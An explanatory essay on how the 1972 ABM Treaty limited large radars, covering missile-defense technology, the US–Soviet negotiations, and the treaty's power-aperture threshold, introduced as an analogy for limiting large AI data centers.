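# Limits on large radars in the 1972 ABM Treaty, and whether large AI data centers could be limited in the same way

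## What did the ABM Treaty limit, and what does a radar do in missile defense?

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (ABM Treaty), formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, restricted US and Soviet defenses against long-range nuclear missiles. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on May 26, 1972, and it entered into force on October 3. It ended on June 13, 2002, six months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *ABM Treaty*.

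The treaty barred each country from defending its whole territory and allowed it a small number of interceptor missiles at fixed places. It also limited large radars, because a nationwide defense needed them and they took years to build. Like these radars, the data centers where companies train AI models are large, expensive and fixed in place, so governments might be able to limit them in a similar way. Whether the comparison holds depends first on what a radar did in a missile defense.

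### How a missile defense of about 1970 worked

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) burns its engines only for the first few minutes of flight. Its warhead then coasts through space and re-enters the atmosphere near the target at about 24,000 feet (7.3 kilometers) per second. To stop the warhead, a defense had to detect it, track it well enough to predict its path, tell it apart from any decoys flying with it, and bring an interceptor close to it. The interceptors of the time carried nuclear warheads, so they did not need to hit the target. A radar on the ground tracked both the target and the interceptor, a computer calculated where the two would meet, and the ground station steered the interceptor there by radio, a method called command guidance.

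Many scientists in the 1950s thought it was impossible to intercept a ballistic missile. *ABM Research and Development at Bell Laboratories* (Bell Laboratories, 1975), a project history written for the Army, describes the dispute. Bell Laboratories, the telephone company's research arm, led the design of the American systems. Its engineers responded to the doubters by simulating about 50,000 intercepts. Then, between June 1962 and November 1963, they fired interceptors of the Nike-Zeus system at real Atlas and Titan missiles over Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. Part I of the history, *History of ABM Development*, lists nine of the 13 tests as successes, three as partial successes and one as a failure. The designers judged the results themselves, though they also used a separate radio instrument to check how close the interceptors came to their targets.

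The tests settled whether one missile could intercept another, but not what would happen in a large attack. Charles Johnson, the technical director of the Army office in charge of Safeguard, the missile defense system the United States was then building, treated that question as the real controversy in *Ballistic-Missile Defense Radars*. A defense might have to make tens or hundreds of intercepts at nearly the same moment while tracking hundreds or thousands of objects, and nobody could predict the result by scaling up from a single engagement. In a large attack, targets cross in front of each other and confuse the tracking, intercept calculations queue up in the computer, and the defender's own nuclear bursts weaken the radar signals.

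Decoys made the defender's task harder. In space there is no air to slow a light balloon, so it keeps pace with a heavy warhead and can look much like one on radar. During re-entry, air slows the balloon more than the warhead, and the warhead pulls ahead. A defender who waited for this separation had very little time left to respond, and some decoys might not separate clearly. Bell Laboratories' engineers warned as early as 1955 that an attacker might make metal rods, cut to match the radar's frequency, with nearly the same ratio of drag to mass as a warhead. In the early 1960s Bell Laboratories and the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory studied other clues, such as the flicker of an echo, its polarization and its change with frequency. No single clue could identify a warhead, so they looked for ways to combine several into one "likelihood" number for each object.

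The older radars could not track so many objects at once. Nike-Zeus tracking radars had dish antennas, and a motor had to turn the whole dish to redirect the beam. Each intercept needed one radar to track the target and another to track the interceptor, so every additional simultaneous intercept required another pair. According to the history's chapter *Nike-X System*, Bell Laboratories judged that adding pairs cost too much for what it gained.

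A phased-array radar steers its beam electronically, without moving its antenna. The antenna is a flat face covered with thousands of small elements, each transmitting the same signal with a slightly different delay, or phase. The waves reinforce one another in one direction and largely cancel in others. To point the beam at an angle α away from straight ahead, the radar's computer sets a phase difference between neighboring elements of (2πd/λ) sin α, where d is the distance between them and λ is the wavelength. If the elements are half a wavelength apart, a beam 30 degrees off center requires a phase difference of 90 degrees between neighbors. Safeguard's Missile Site Radar could change direction in a few microseconds. It could point its beam at one object, switch to another and return before the first had moved far, so it could track many objects almost at once.

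Such a radar is useful only with a computer fast enough to process its measurements. Johnson estimated that a single Safeguard processor needed one or two milliseconds to update an object's predicted path after each radar measurement. About 100 measurements per object, spread over several minutes, were enough. On average, each object took less than a millisecond of processor time per second, so one processor could track more than 1,000 objects at once. Each calculation to guide an interceptor took longer, but far fewer interceptors were in flight than objects to track.

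### Safeguard and its two radars

Nixon announced Safeguard in March 1969. It was meant to protect American Minuteman ICBMs and bombers from a Soviet first strike, and the population from a small Chinese attack or an accidental launch. The full plan included twelve interceptor batteries and seven long-range radars around the edge of the country, with a command center in Colorado. The Army completed only one site, near Grand Forks, North Dakota.

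Two radars of very different design divided the work there:

| | Perimeter Acquisition Radar | Missile Site Radar |
|---|---|---|
| Main job | Find and track missiles at long range | Track targets precisely and guide interceptors |
| Antenna faces | One, facing almost due north | Four, covering the whole sky |
| Antenna elements | 6,888 | About 5,000 on each face |
| Frequency band | UHF | S-band (shorter waves, finer detail) |
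| Range | About 1,800 miles | Several hundred kilometers |
| Guides interceptors | No | Yes |

The Perimeter Acquisition Radar would have been the first to detect a Soviet missile coming over the Arctic, leaving six minutes for an intercept, according to HistoryNet, a popular history site. The radar's computers picked out the threatening objects, predicted their paths and sent the results by data link to the Missile Site Radar, which the Historic American Engineering Record's *Safeguard Missile Site Radar Facility* places about 40 kilometers away. The Missile Site Radar facility combined these tracks with its own, assigned interceptors to targets, and launched and steered the interceptors.

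The system used two kinds of interceptor. Spartan was a long-range missile that met warheads above the atmosphere, several hundred kilometers from its launch site, and its large nuclear charge could destroy them from several kilometers away. With the Perimeter Acquisition Radar's data, the defense could begin a Spartan intercept earlier and farther out than with the Missile Site Radar alone. Sprint was the last resort, a small and extremely fast missile for warheads that had already re-entered the atmosphere and shed their lighter decoys. In the plans for the earlier Nike-X system, a typical Sprint intercept would occur at 40,000 feet, about ten seconds after launch. Sprint's charge was much smaller than Spartan's, so the radar had to guide it more precisely. According to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*, North Dakota had 30 Spartans and 70 Sprints, the full 100 interceptors the treaty allowed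 at one site.

When planners introduced the Perimeter Acquisition Radar in 1965, it was an early-warning radar with no protection against nuclear blast, according to the history's chapter *Perimeter Acquisition Radar*. In 1967 they made it part of the missile defense by giving it the further job of tracking targets for Spartan. Because it now had to keep working during a nuclear battle, they changed the design to put it in a hardened building and move it from VHF to the higher UHF band, where nuclear explosions in the upper atmosphere disturb radar signals less. The change required four times the transmitter power.

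The resulting building was 128 feet high, on a base 200 feet square. It had a concrete face seven feet thick and contained 17 million pounds of reinforcing steel. Construction started in April 1970, and the site reached initial operational status in April 1975. Johnson estimated the cost of each Safeguard radar, of either type, at $150 million to $200 million. The radar electronics accounted for a quarter of that, and the building and power plant together for more than a third.

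Nobody found out whether Safeguard would have worked against a heavy attack. The prototype at Kwajalein had a Missile Site Radar and both kinds of interceptor, but no Perimeter Acquisition Radar. Its tests included no nuclear explosions and far fewer objects than the designers envisioned in an attack, according to the history's chapter *Safeguard System Evaluation*. Nixon's science advisers and people at Bell Laboratories had doubts about the system, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records. The North Dakota system went on inactive status in 1976.

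### What the treaty prohibited and allowed

Even defenses that might not work could speed up the arms race, because each side had to plan for the possibility that the other's would. If the United States and the Soviet Union both built nationwide defenses, each would need more missiles to be sure of getting through, and new missiles could carry several independently aimed warheads. More warheads would then lead each side to want more interceptors. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) recounts that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, made this argument to Congress in June 1972. The chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, had already expressed concern that missile defenses were destabilizing, and the treaty's preamble gives the same reason for limiting them. In May 1969, however, Kissinger had advised Nixon that a complete ban was "probably not in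 our interest", since it would strengthen the Soviet ability to retaliate. He and Nixon also valued Safeguard partly as a bargaining chip. Congress's reluctance to fund it and Soviet interest in a strict limit pushed them toward the treaty.

The treaty's central rule, in Article I, barred each side from building a missile defense covering its national territory and required it "not to provide a base for such a defense". Each side also agreed not to defend any individual region, except where the treaty allowed. The Soviet side proposed an explicit ban on nationwide missile defenses and, by Burr's account, the Americans readily accepted.

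The word "base" is important for radars. In its June 1972 letter submitting the treaty to Nixon, the State Department explained that the prohibition would cover ABM radars that could serve as the groundwork for a nationwide system, as well as radars built for other purposes but capable of the ABM role. A country could therefore break Article I without deploying any interceptors. The text does not define a base or specify how many radars would amount to one. The measurable limits are in more specific articles.

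Article II defined an ABM system by its function, as one that counters strategic ballistic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Components counted even while they were under construction, under repair or in storage. Article III permitted each side two deployment areas of 150-kilometer radius, one around the national capital and one around a field of ICBM silos. Each area could have up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors, along with a restricted set of radars. The centers of the two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart so that they could not merge into a larger regional defense. In a protocol signed on July 3, 1974, the two governments reduced the allowance to one area each. The Soviet Union kept Moscow, and the United States kept Grand Forks.

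The limits had an immediate effect in Montana, where the Army had been building a second Safeguard site near Malmstrom Air Force Base. Work on the site's Perimeter Acquisition Radar stopped in August 1972.

Other articles kept the two sides from getting around these numerical limits. Neither side could develop, test or deploy ABM components at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land, or build launchers that reloaded rapidly. Neither could give air-defense missiles or other equipment the ability to stop strategic missiles. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the national territory and face outward, and a companion statement restricted phased-array radars above a set size anywhere. The treaty had no expiry date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests.

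### How each side could check on the other

Under Article XII, each government relied on its own "national technical means" to check the other's compliance. This is the diplomatic term for satellites and other intelligence systems that work without entering the other side's territory. The treaty provided for no inspectors. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's systems, which the State Department pointed out ruled out interfering with an observation satellite in orbit. Each also promised not to obstruct those systems through deliberate concealment, though this did not require either side to change its existing construction or assembly practices.

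Satellite photographs can show a new building without making its purpose clear. For such cases, Article XIII called for a joint US–Soviet body, the Standing Consultative Commission, which the two governments set up by a memorandum of December 21, 1972. The State Department expected that one side would raise a question about something its intelligence systems had observed, and that the other could supply information to clear the matter up, though it did not have to. The commission also agreed on procedures for dismantling forbidden equipment and considered amendments, but Article XIII gave it no power to rule on a dispute or penalize a violation. If the two governments disagreed about what a radar was for, they had to settle it between themselves, and a side that remained dissatisfied could protest, respond in kind or withdraw from the treaty.

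## Why limit radars as well as interceptors?

The simplest way to limit missile defenses would have been to cap the number of interceptors, and a Soviet draft treaty of early 1971 did little else. On May 3, 1971, Harold Brown, a physicist and former secretary of the Air Force who was on the US delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), wrote to Kissinger to explain why the draft troubled him. Kissinger's aide Wayne Smith summarized the letter in *Harold Brown on SALT* (1971) and judged its arguments persuasive, though not entirely new.

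Brown wrote that a limit of 100 missiles and launchers "by itself does not mean very much", because the Soviet Union could build extra ones, store them, and move them into place later. If it already had enough radars within 200 miles of Moscow, it could then quickly create a heavy defense. With interceptors that had a range of several hundred miles, that defense might cover everything within 300 or 400 miles of Moscow, and the higher figure would be just enough to include Leningrad.

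The argument turns on which part of a defense takes longest to prepare. A country needs both radars and interceptors, and it can work on both at once, so the time to a working defense is roughly the longer of the two:

T = max(T of radars, T of interceptors)

The Perimeter Acquisition Radar in North Dakota took five years from the start of construction to initial operation. Suppose a country could install stored interceptors in six months. It would need five years to have a working defense if it started with no radars, but only six months if the radars were already standing. Its rival would have less than six months to respond, because the work would go unnoticed for some weeks. A ceiling on interceptors would not change either figure. The final treaty's ceiling applied to interceptors "at launch sites", in the State Department's words, so it did not limit how many missiles a country kept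 elsewhere.

Some American officials saw the value of such a head start and wanted one for the United States. In *SALT ABM Proposals* (1970), David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, urged Nixon to keep open the option of a defense site in the northern plains. Packard conceded that a site as small as Moscow's would have too few interceptors to protect American missiles against a heavy attack, but it would be "a basic system which could be expanded" if the Soviets cheated or left the agreement. Brown thought Soviet officials valued Safeguard far more highly than he did, especially as the infrastructure for a "thick" defense, one that could stop a large attack.

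### Five tests of a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a component that a forbidden capability requires and that outsiders can watch and limit more easily than the rest. Large radars fit that description only if five things were true: a nationwide defense needed them, they took a long time to build, they were visible to the other side, they could be measured against a simple threshold, and nothing else could readily replace them. Brown and the Pentagon's planners argued these points separately, in letters and position papers, with better evidence for some than for others.

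ABM systems depended on their radars. The Pentagon made this claim most strongly in October 1971, in *Limitations on Modern ABM Radar Complexes*, a paper for the officials who prepared the American negotiating position. In it, the defense secretary's representative called the radar infrastructure "the fundamental element in controlling the expansion, clandestine or legal, of ABM systems". Safeguard's design supported him. Scientists who opposed Safeguard also thought it depended on its radars, but they considered this a flaw. According to the National Academies Press' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control*, they argued that the few radars on which the system completely relied were its weakest links, because a nuclear attack could easily destroy them. This agreement is more convincing because supporters and opponents of missile defense had different reasons for stressing the radars.

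This dependence also gave the United States a military reason to keep Soviet radars few. An attacker can blind the whole defense by destroying its radars, unless the defender has spares. Limiting only interceptors would not have preserved this vulnerability. In the October 1971 paper, the State Department's representative was willing to let the Soviets have a third complex of large detection radars around Moscow. The three would watch different directions with little overlap, he reasoned, so the United States would need to destroy only one to weaken the defense badly in that sector. The following month, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *OSD Position Summary* called the vulnerability of the Soviet radar base "of paramount importance" to the long-term viability of an agreement.

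Brown argued that stored launchers could be moved into place faster than a radar network could be created, but his letter does not estimate how long a large radar took to build. The five-year project in North Dakota supports him, but it is only one American case. The Office of the Secretary of Defense expected even a short-range defense of missile silos to take "a number of years" to deploy. That estimate covered an entire American system, including interceptors, so it does not show that radars were the slowest part. Brown also made his point about rapid installation "particularly" for Soviet interceptors, and did not claim that every kind of interceptor could go into service at short notice.

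A large radar is easier to spot than a stored interceptor because it needs a clear view of the sky and stands in a large, fixed building like the one in North Dakota, while an interceptor can sit in an ordinary warehouse. The October 1971 paper also contains some evidence that American intelligence could follow radar construction as it happened. It reports that Soviet crews were building new radars to guide interceptors at two ABM sites near Moscow that the Soviets had earlier abandoned, and "possibly" at a third. It also reports that four existing sites still used older dish antennas. The word "possibly" shows that even a count of construction sites could be uncertain.

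Visibility mattered more because there would be no inspectors. In March 1972 Nixon told the delegation not to make its planned statement on "selective direct observation", a limited form of on-site checking. The instruction is in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 158*, which set out the American position for the last round of talks.

**Radars could be measured against a simple threshold.** In July 1971 the United States proposed a limit of one million watt-square meters on a radar's average power multiplied by its antenna area. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, a phased-array radar above this size had an "inherent capability" for missile defense, even if its owner had built it for air defense and never tested it against missiles. Any new radar this large would raise suspicion, and a size limit would let the two governments restrict it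 based on its capability without first establishing its purpose. The planners also wanted precise limits on every component so that confidence in the agreement would last.

A numerical limit is easy to write into a treaty, but a foreign radar's power is harder to estimate than the size of its building. According to Brown's letter, the Soviet negotiators objected that radar limits in general were too complex. In case they persisted, he suggested replying that a ban on all missile defenses would be clearer and easier to define, so a side that really wanted simplicity could accept that.

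The most disputed claim was that ABM radars would be hard to replace. The Soviet Union had a very large air-defense network, and some American officials feared that it could upgrade the missiles to intercept warheads. If it could, air-defense radars might do part of the work of ABM radars. Brown considered such an upgrade "theoretically possible but practically not possible". He added that anyone who did worry about it should want radar limits all the more, because the Soviets might link powerful ABM radars near Moscow to air-defense missiles outside the permitted area. On this view, the substitute interceptors would still depend on large radars. Wayne Smith listed Brown's dismissal of the upgrade problem among the letter's main weaknesses, though he did not think it defeated the argument.

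New technology might also have replaced radars, and the US government changed its position on whether to allow that. In July 1971 the National Security Council's *Further Instructions for the Strategic Arms Limitations Talks at Helsinki (SALT V)* (1971) tentatively favored an agreement that would leave each side free to deploy future defenses that used no interceptor missiles, launchers or radars. Under the final treaty, the State Department explained, neither side could deploy a new device capable of substituting for an ABM radar unless the two first agreed on specific limits and amended the treaty. A device that only assisted the radars was allowed. The American negotiators also had instructions to say, if the Soviets asked, that the ban on space-based components did not cover satellites that detect missile launches. The treaty's drafters therefore relied on a legal barrier to replacing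 radars rather than on radars being irreplaceable, and that barrier would work only as long as both sides observed it.

### How the two sides negotiated the limits, 1969–1972

SALT opened in Helsinki in November 1969 with statements of general aims. Paul Nitze, a member of the American delegation, recalled in a 1987 interview (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Paul Nitze*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting) that he drafted most of the first few American statements and that the participants on his side did not differ very much at that stage. They later disagreed about radars. The Department of State's *Index* to its published records of the talks lists radars under eleven sets of presidential instructions, from the first substantive proposals in 1970 to the eve of the Moscow summit in May 1972.

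In April 1970 the United States offered several possible agreements, including one that would allow each country to defend only its capital. Burr writes that Nixon and Kissinger may have expected Moscow to reject this option, which would have helped them persuade Congress to pay for more Safeguard sites. Instead, the Soviet delegation took it up and reaffirmed its interest that August. The two sides shared an idea of where a defense might be located long before they agreed on what equipment it could include.

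On December 1, 1970, Semenov told the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, that the Soviet side wanted a separate agreement on missile defenses. Packard objected that the United States would give up Safeguard without any limit on the Soviet missiles it was meant to stop. The deadlock lasted until May 1971, when the two governments agreed to negotiate a permanent ABM treaty alongside a temporary freeze on some offensive missiles.

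Meanwhile, the Soviet side had proposed a draft treaty that would have restricted the area around its capital in which each country could place ABM radars. Brown reported that the draft did not limit the number or quality of these radars, or the missile-defense capability of early-warning radars and air-defense systems. He proposed that the United States, which had been asking to keep four Safeguard sites, come down to two, or even one, if the Soviets accepted tight limits on radars. The agreement would specify the numbers, locations and types of radars each side could have, including both those that searched for missiles and those that guided interceptors. Supplementary limits would cover the large Soviet early-warning radars that NATO called Hen House.

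Brown also worried about a willingness he had seen among the Joint Chiefs of Staff and in the State Department to drop the radar limits. He suspected that some officials hoped lax rules would help Safeguard, because the American public might support more defenses at home if the Soviets built 50 radars inside their permitted area. Brown called this "poor politics and worse security policy", because he thought an expanded radar network would tempt Soviet leaders to take risks in a crisis. Kissinger replied on May 15 that the letter raised important issues, "particularly with regard to radar deployment limitation".

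The American proposal of July 27, 1971 contained three separate controls, which the Department of Defense described in its October paper:

- The Soviet Union would keep the early-warning radars it had in operation or under construction, and build no more.
- Each side could put new ABM radars only in a limited number of small areas called modern ABM radar complexes. Those defending Moscow had to be within 100 kilometers of the city.
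- Neither side could deploy any other phased-array radar larger than one million watt-square meters without the other's agreement, except for those already operating or under construction.

The last of these gave each government a veto over the other's large radars, including civilian ones. Nixon had approved it only a week earlier, changing his previous instructions.

This account of the Soviet reasons for resisting relies on American sources, which may not present them fairly. The Soviet negotiators complained of complexity and argued that four new complexes, added to the four older ones around Moscow, were too few to support 100 interceptors. The Office of the Secretary of Defense found this unpersuasive, but the State Department's representative was more sympathetic. The large radar that detected and tracked missiles for the Moscow defense, which NATO called Dog House, did not cover every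 direction of attack, so he expected the Soviets to insist on at least two more antenna faces of that class. He also expected them to want modern replacements for the dish antennas that guided their interceptors. He was willing to allow both, provided that the radars' power matched their purpose and that the Soviets built no more guidance radars than 100 launchers required.

The Soviet side was open to some technical restrictions. On September 7 it proposed letting each country also defend some of its missile silos, but only with components that could not serve as part of a nationwide defense. The Pentagon took this to mean short-range interceptors and radars close to the silos, and it was ready to suggest criteria for both.

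By autumn, American agencies disagreed about how hard to press for radar limits. The Defense Department wanted to keep the principle of radar complexes and, if necessary, raise the number from four to six. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency preferred as few complexes as possible but would consider compromises that kept the Moscow system vulnerable and prevented a strong regional defense. For other large phased-array radars, the Joint Chiefs would have accepted a requirement to consult the other side before building. Packard believed that building them should require mutual agreement.

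Nixon's National Security Council instructions of March 1972 adopted the Pentagon's fallback of six complexes around the capital and accepted the larger deployment area the Soviets preferred, 150 kilometers in radius. The delegation was to press for radar complexes at missile fields too. If the Soviets continued to refuse, it could explore limits on the number and size of radars there instead. It was also to keep seeking strict limits on other large phased-array radars, either through the veto or through an alternative the United States had offered on January 26.

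The Soviets made a new proposal on April 6. Four days later, Secretary of State William Rogers told the delegation that Nixon found it unacceptable in its present form (Rogers 1972, *Further instructions on our ABM position*). He instructed the negotiators to pursue the radar complexes and not yet use the fallback for missile fields. The final treaty still followed the fallback's approach, with more generous numbers.

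| Kind of radar | American proposal, July 1971 | Treaty, May 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| ABM radars around the capital | Four new complexes, within 100 km | Six complexes, each up to 3 km across, within 150 km; older Soviet dish radars could remain |
| ABM radars at a missile field | A limited number of complexes | Two large radars comparable to those at Grand Forks, and up to 18 smaller ones |
| Early-warning radars | No new ones | New ones only at the edge of the country, facing outward |
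| Other large phased-array radars | None above one million watt-square meters without mutual agreement | None above three million, except for tracking objects in space or verifying treaties |

Both sides made large concessions. The Soviet Union's first draft left the number and power of radars unspecified, but it later accepted a size limit that even covered air-defense and air-traffic radars. The United States gave up the veto and the freeze on warning radars that it had sought, and accepted a threshold three times as high as the one it had proposed.

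The treaty's limits around Moscow only partly met Brown's concern. The treaty did not limit the number or power of radars inside the six complexes, so the Soviets could still build a strong radar base there. But the complexes together covered at most about 42 square kilometers of a deployment area of more than 70,000. All the phased-array ABM radars defending the capital had to be inside the complexes, where an attacker could find and destroy them. The United States wanted the defense to be both small and vulnerable, and the limits did more to keep it vulnerable.

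### Why the treaty could not ban large radars

Both governments wanted to keep using large radars for purposes such as early warning. A country that can detect an attack early is harder to disarm by surprise, which was part of Brown's argument for stability. He wrote that if the United States could launch its Minuteman missiles on unambiguous warning, the Soviets would risk hitting empty silos and would have less reason to attack them. A treaty that removed warning radars along with ABM radars would have weakened this deterrent.

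Even radars built for missile defense had some value for warning. The American *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) defended the planned sites partly by arguing that their large radars, protected by interceptors, could give a president critical information during an attack and so let him consider responses short of all-out nuclear war. Governments also used large radars to track satellites and to observe the other side's missile activities, which was one way to check compliance with the treaty.

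The United States used its acceptance of new warning radars to bargain for a limit on other large phased-array radars. By September 1971 the negotiators had a provisional text that would permit new warning radars under restrictions. In November the Office of the Secretary of Defense was willing to accept that text in order to win the broader limit. Its condition was that the negotiating record make clear that warning radars had to remain vulnerable to missile attack and that neither side should strengthen the air defenses around them. In March 1972 Nixon told the delegation to withhold final acceptance until the two sides had settled the broader limit. He did not insist on the Pentagon's condition, and he instructed the negotiators to make no further statement about defending warning radars.

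According to the State Department, the final rule on where new warning radars could be built was meant to minimize how much they could help defend the interior. Existing warning radars could stay where they were. The size limit did not apply to radars that tracked objects in space or helped verify agreements, and the two sides set no rule about where those radars could be built or which way they could face. This exemption depended entirely on a radar's purpose, and the treaty included no measurement that would determine it.

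## How did the treaty measure a radar's size?

The treaty measured a phased-array radar by multiplying the average power it emits, in watts, by the area of its antenna, in square meters. Engineers call the result the power-aperture product. A radar that emits an average of 100,000 watts from a 30-square-meter antenna has a product of three million watt-square meters, which was the treaty's limit for most purposes. A phased-array radar above the limit is called a large phased-array radar, or LPAR.

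By May 1972, the negotiators had defined a radar's "potential" as this product. They had earlier used the word more loosely. *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the collection of interpretations attached to the treaty, includes a July 1970 American statement that the Soviet Hen House radars had "a significant ABM potential" because they could detect and track warheads at great distances.

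### Why power times area

A search radar sweeps its beam repeatedly over a region of sky. It must put enough energy on any object there for the echo to stand out from the noise in its receiver. We can derive the range at which it can do this in four steps.

1. In a scan lasting t seconds, a radar with mean power P sends out P·t joules. It spreads them over a solid angle Ω, in steradians (the whole sky above the horizon is about 6.3 steradians). At distance R this region has an area of Ω·R², so each square meter receives P·t/(Ω·R²) joules.
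2. A target there reflects some of the energy. Its radar cross-section σ, in square meters, expresses how strongly it does so, and the reflected energy is σ·P·t/(Ω·R²).
3. If the reflection spreads evenly in all directions, it covers a sphere of area 4π·R² by the time it gets back to the radar. An antenna of area A therefore collects P·A·σ·t/(4π·Ω·R⁴).
4. The receiver's own noise has an energy of k·T, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the effective noise temperature in kelvins. Imperfect equipment and the atmosphere weaken the echo by a factor L. The radar detects the target if the remaining echo exceeds the noise by a required signal-to-noise ratio, SNR.

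Solving for the greatest distance at which this happens gives the search-radar equation:

R⁴ = P·A·σ·t / (4π·k·T·L·SNR·Ω)

Only the product of power and antenna area matters, so a builder can halve the antenna's area and make up for it by doubling the power. A limit on either one alone would therefore have been easy to evade. The relevant power is the mean, because the echo depends on the total energy the radar sends out during the scan, not on the peak power of a single pulse.

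The size of the transmitting antenna makes no difference to the search. A larger antenna forms a narrower and more intense beam, but the beam then has more positions to visit and less time to spend at each, and the two effects cancel. The area in the equation is that of the receiving antenna, although most phased arrays use one antenna for both jobs. Johnson explained this in his 1970 article on Safeguard's radars, where he summed up search performance in a shorter form:

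σ·P·A/T ~ Ω/t

The right-hand side is the amount of sky the radar covers per second. At a fixed range, doubling the power-aperture product doubles it.

### A worked example

Suppose a radar exactly at the treaty limit searches one steradian, about a sixth of the sky, every ten seconds for a warhead with a radar cross-section of 0.1 square meters. The radar has a noise temperature of 500 kelvins, loses a factor of 10 in signal, and needs a signal-to-noise ratio of 20.

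The top of the fraction is 3,000,000 × 0.1 × 10, or three million. The bottom is 4π × (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 500 × 10 × 20 × 1, or about 1.73 × 10⁻¹⁷. Dividing gives R⁴ ≈ 1.73 × 10²³, and the fourth root is about 650 kilometers. A warhead flying straight at the radar at 7.3 kilometers per second would cover that distance in roughly a minute and a half.

A radar with 20 times the power-aperture product would have a range of only about 1,360 kilometers, because range grows with the fourth root of the product, and the fourth root of 20 is 2.1. The extra power and area would be more useful for covering more sky. At the original 650 kilometers, the bigger radar could search 20 times as much sky in the same ten seconds.

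These assumptions are realistic, though other choices would move the answer by a few hundred kilometers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016), a critical study of American missile defense, cites a receiver noise figure for the Navy's Aegis SPY-1A radar that corresponds to about 480 kelvins. It also quotes a published claim that a later version of the SPY-1 could track an object the size of a golf ball at more than 165 kilometers. Using the fourth-root rule, the study converts this to at least 310 kilometers for a warhead with a radar cross-section of 0.03 square meters. The equation gives about 300 kilometers for a radar of the SPY-1's size under the assumptions above. The close match is partly luck, since the published claim does not specify how much sky the radar was searching.

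The United States conceded a limit of three million instead of one million. Because range grows with the fourth root of the power-aperture product, the higher limit extends the range of the radar in the example by about a third, from 490 to 650 kilometers. It also triples the sky the radar can search at any given range, which matters more than the added range for a defense facing many warheads from different directions.

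### Where the figure of three million came from

The two governments took the figure of three million from an existing radar, Safeguard's Missile Site Radar. The equation has no natural dividing line at that value, since a radar of 3.1 million is hardly better than one of 2.9 million.

American officials first wanted a limit that their own radar would have exceeded. The National Security Council instructions of March 1972 included a fallback for missile fields, which was a ceiling of one million on ABM radars with an exception for the four Safeguard radars at the two American sites. That spring Semenov offered a different way to set the ceiling for large phased-array radars outside the missile defenses. Gerard Smith told Kissinger in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation* that the Soviets would accept the size of the smallest ABM radar as the limit if the United States dropped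 its demand for consultation before either side built a large phased-array radar of this kind. Nitze approved the Soviet wording.

This choice had some logic because the Missile Site Radar guided interceptors, and any radar of the same size might have enough power and antenna area to do the same. But it was also convenient for the United States, because the treaty permitted the Missile Site Radar at Grand Forks in any case.

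Article III required each of the 18 lesser radars at a missile field to have less potential than the Missile Site Radar, the smaller of the two large radars at Grand Forks. Agreed Statement B, one of seven such statements that the heads of the two delegations initialed on May 26, 1972, gave this limit a number. In it, the governments agreed that the Missile Site Radar's potential "is considered for purposes of the Treaty to be three million".

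The words "is considered" make this a convention, not a measurement. The statement includes no calculation and no rule for radars with several antenna faces. Johnson gave the diameter of the Missile Site Radar's antenna as 4.1 meters, or an area of about 13 square meters. If the negotiators counted one face, three million implies a mean power of about 230 kilowatts. If they counted all four, it implies less than 60 kilowatts. Because the two sides agreed on the result, they did not have to settle how many of the Missile Site Radar's faces to count, but the same question could come up for any other radar with more than one face.

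### The general limit and its exceptions

Agreed Statement F applied the same figure to phased-array radars of every kind. Neither side was to deploy one with a potential above three million, with five exceptions:

- ABM radars in the deployment areas that Article III permitted
- radars at the ABM test ranges covered by Article IV
- early-warning radars that met the conditions of Article VI
- radars for tracking objects in outer space
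- radars used as national technical means of verification

A country could therefore build an air-defense or air-traffic radar of any size only if the radar was not a phased array. A mechanically steered dish can also have a high power-aperture product, but it turns too slowly to cope with a large attack. The State Department assured Nixon that the limit in Statement F would not affect any non-ABM radar the United States was then planning.

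An outside observer could partly check the exceptions for ABM sites and test ranges by looking at where a radar stood. Location didn't help in checking the exception for space tracking, which the Soviet Union later claimed for its radar near Krasnoyarsk.

In April 1972 the American delegation named White Sands in New Mexico and Kwajalein Atoll as the American test ranges and Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan as the Soviet one. The Soviet delegation did not supply a list and replied that national means of intelligence were enough to identify the ranges. Six years later the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI* recognized that a second Soviet range, on the Kamchatka Peninsula, had existed when the treaty was signed. Either side could add a range, but it had to notify the other no later than 30 days after starting to build an ABM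 launcher or radar antenna there, not counting excavation.

The two governments also used the three-million threshold to decide where to allow instrumentation radars, which take measurements during weapons tests. The American commissioner set out the rules for his side in *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (1978), and his Soviet counterpart made a parallel statement the same day in *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov* (1978).

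| Instrumentation radar | Where it could stand |
|---|---|
| Phased array above three million | ABM test ranges only |
| Phased array up to three million that measures strategic missiles in flight | ABM test ranges, or places where test missiles land |
| Phased array up to three million that does not measure them | Anywhere |
| Any other type of radar | Anywhere |

For the smaller phased arrays, the two sides had to add a rule about what the radar observed, because size alone did not determine whether a radar was limited.

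### Which radars were above the line?

For a given antenna, a radar exceeds the limit when its mean power in watts is more than three million divided by the antenna's area in square meters. Radars with very large antennas are therefore easy to classify, because even a weak transmitter puts them over the limit. An early design for the Perimeter Acquisition Radar had a receiving antenna 30.5 meters across, with an area of about 730 square meters. A radar with an antenna that large exceeds the limit if it emits more than about four kilowatts, roughly the power used by two electric kettles, and no one would build so large a radar with so weak a transmitter. The finished Perimeter Acquisition Radar was over the limit by definition, since Statement B used its smaller partner as the standard.

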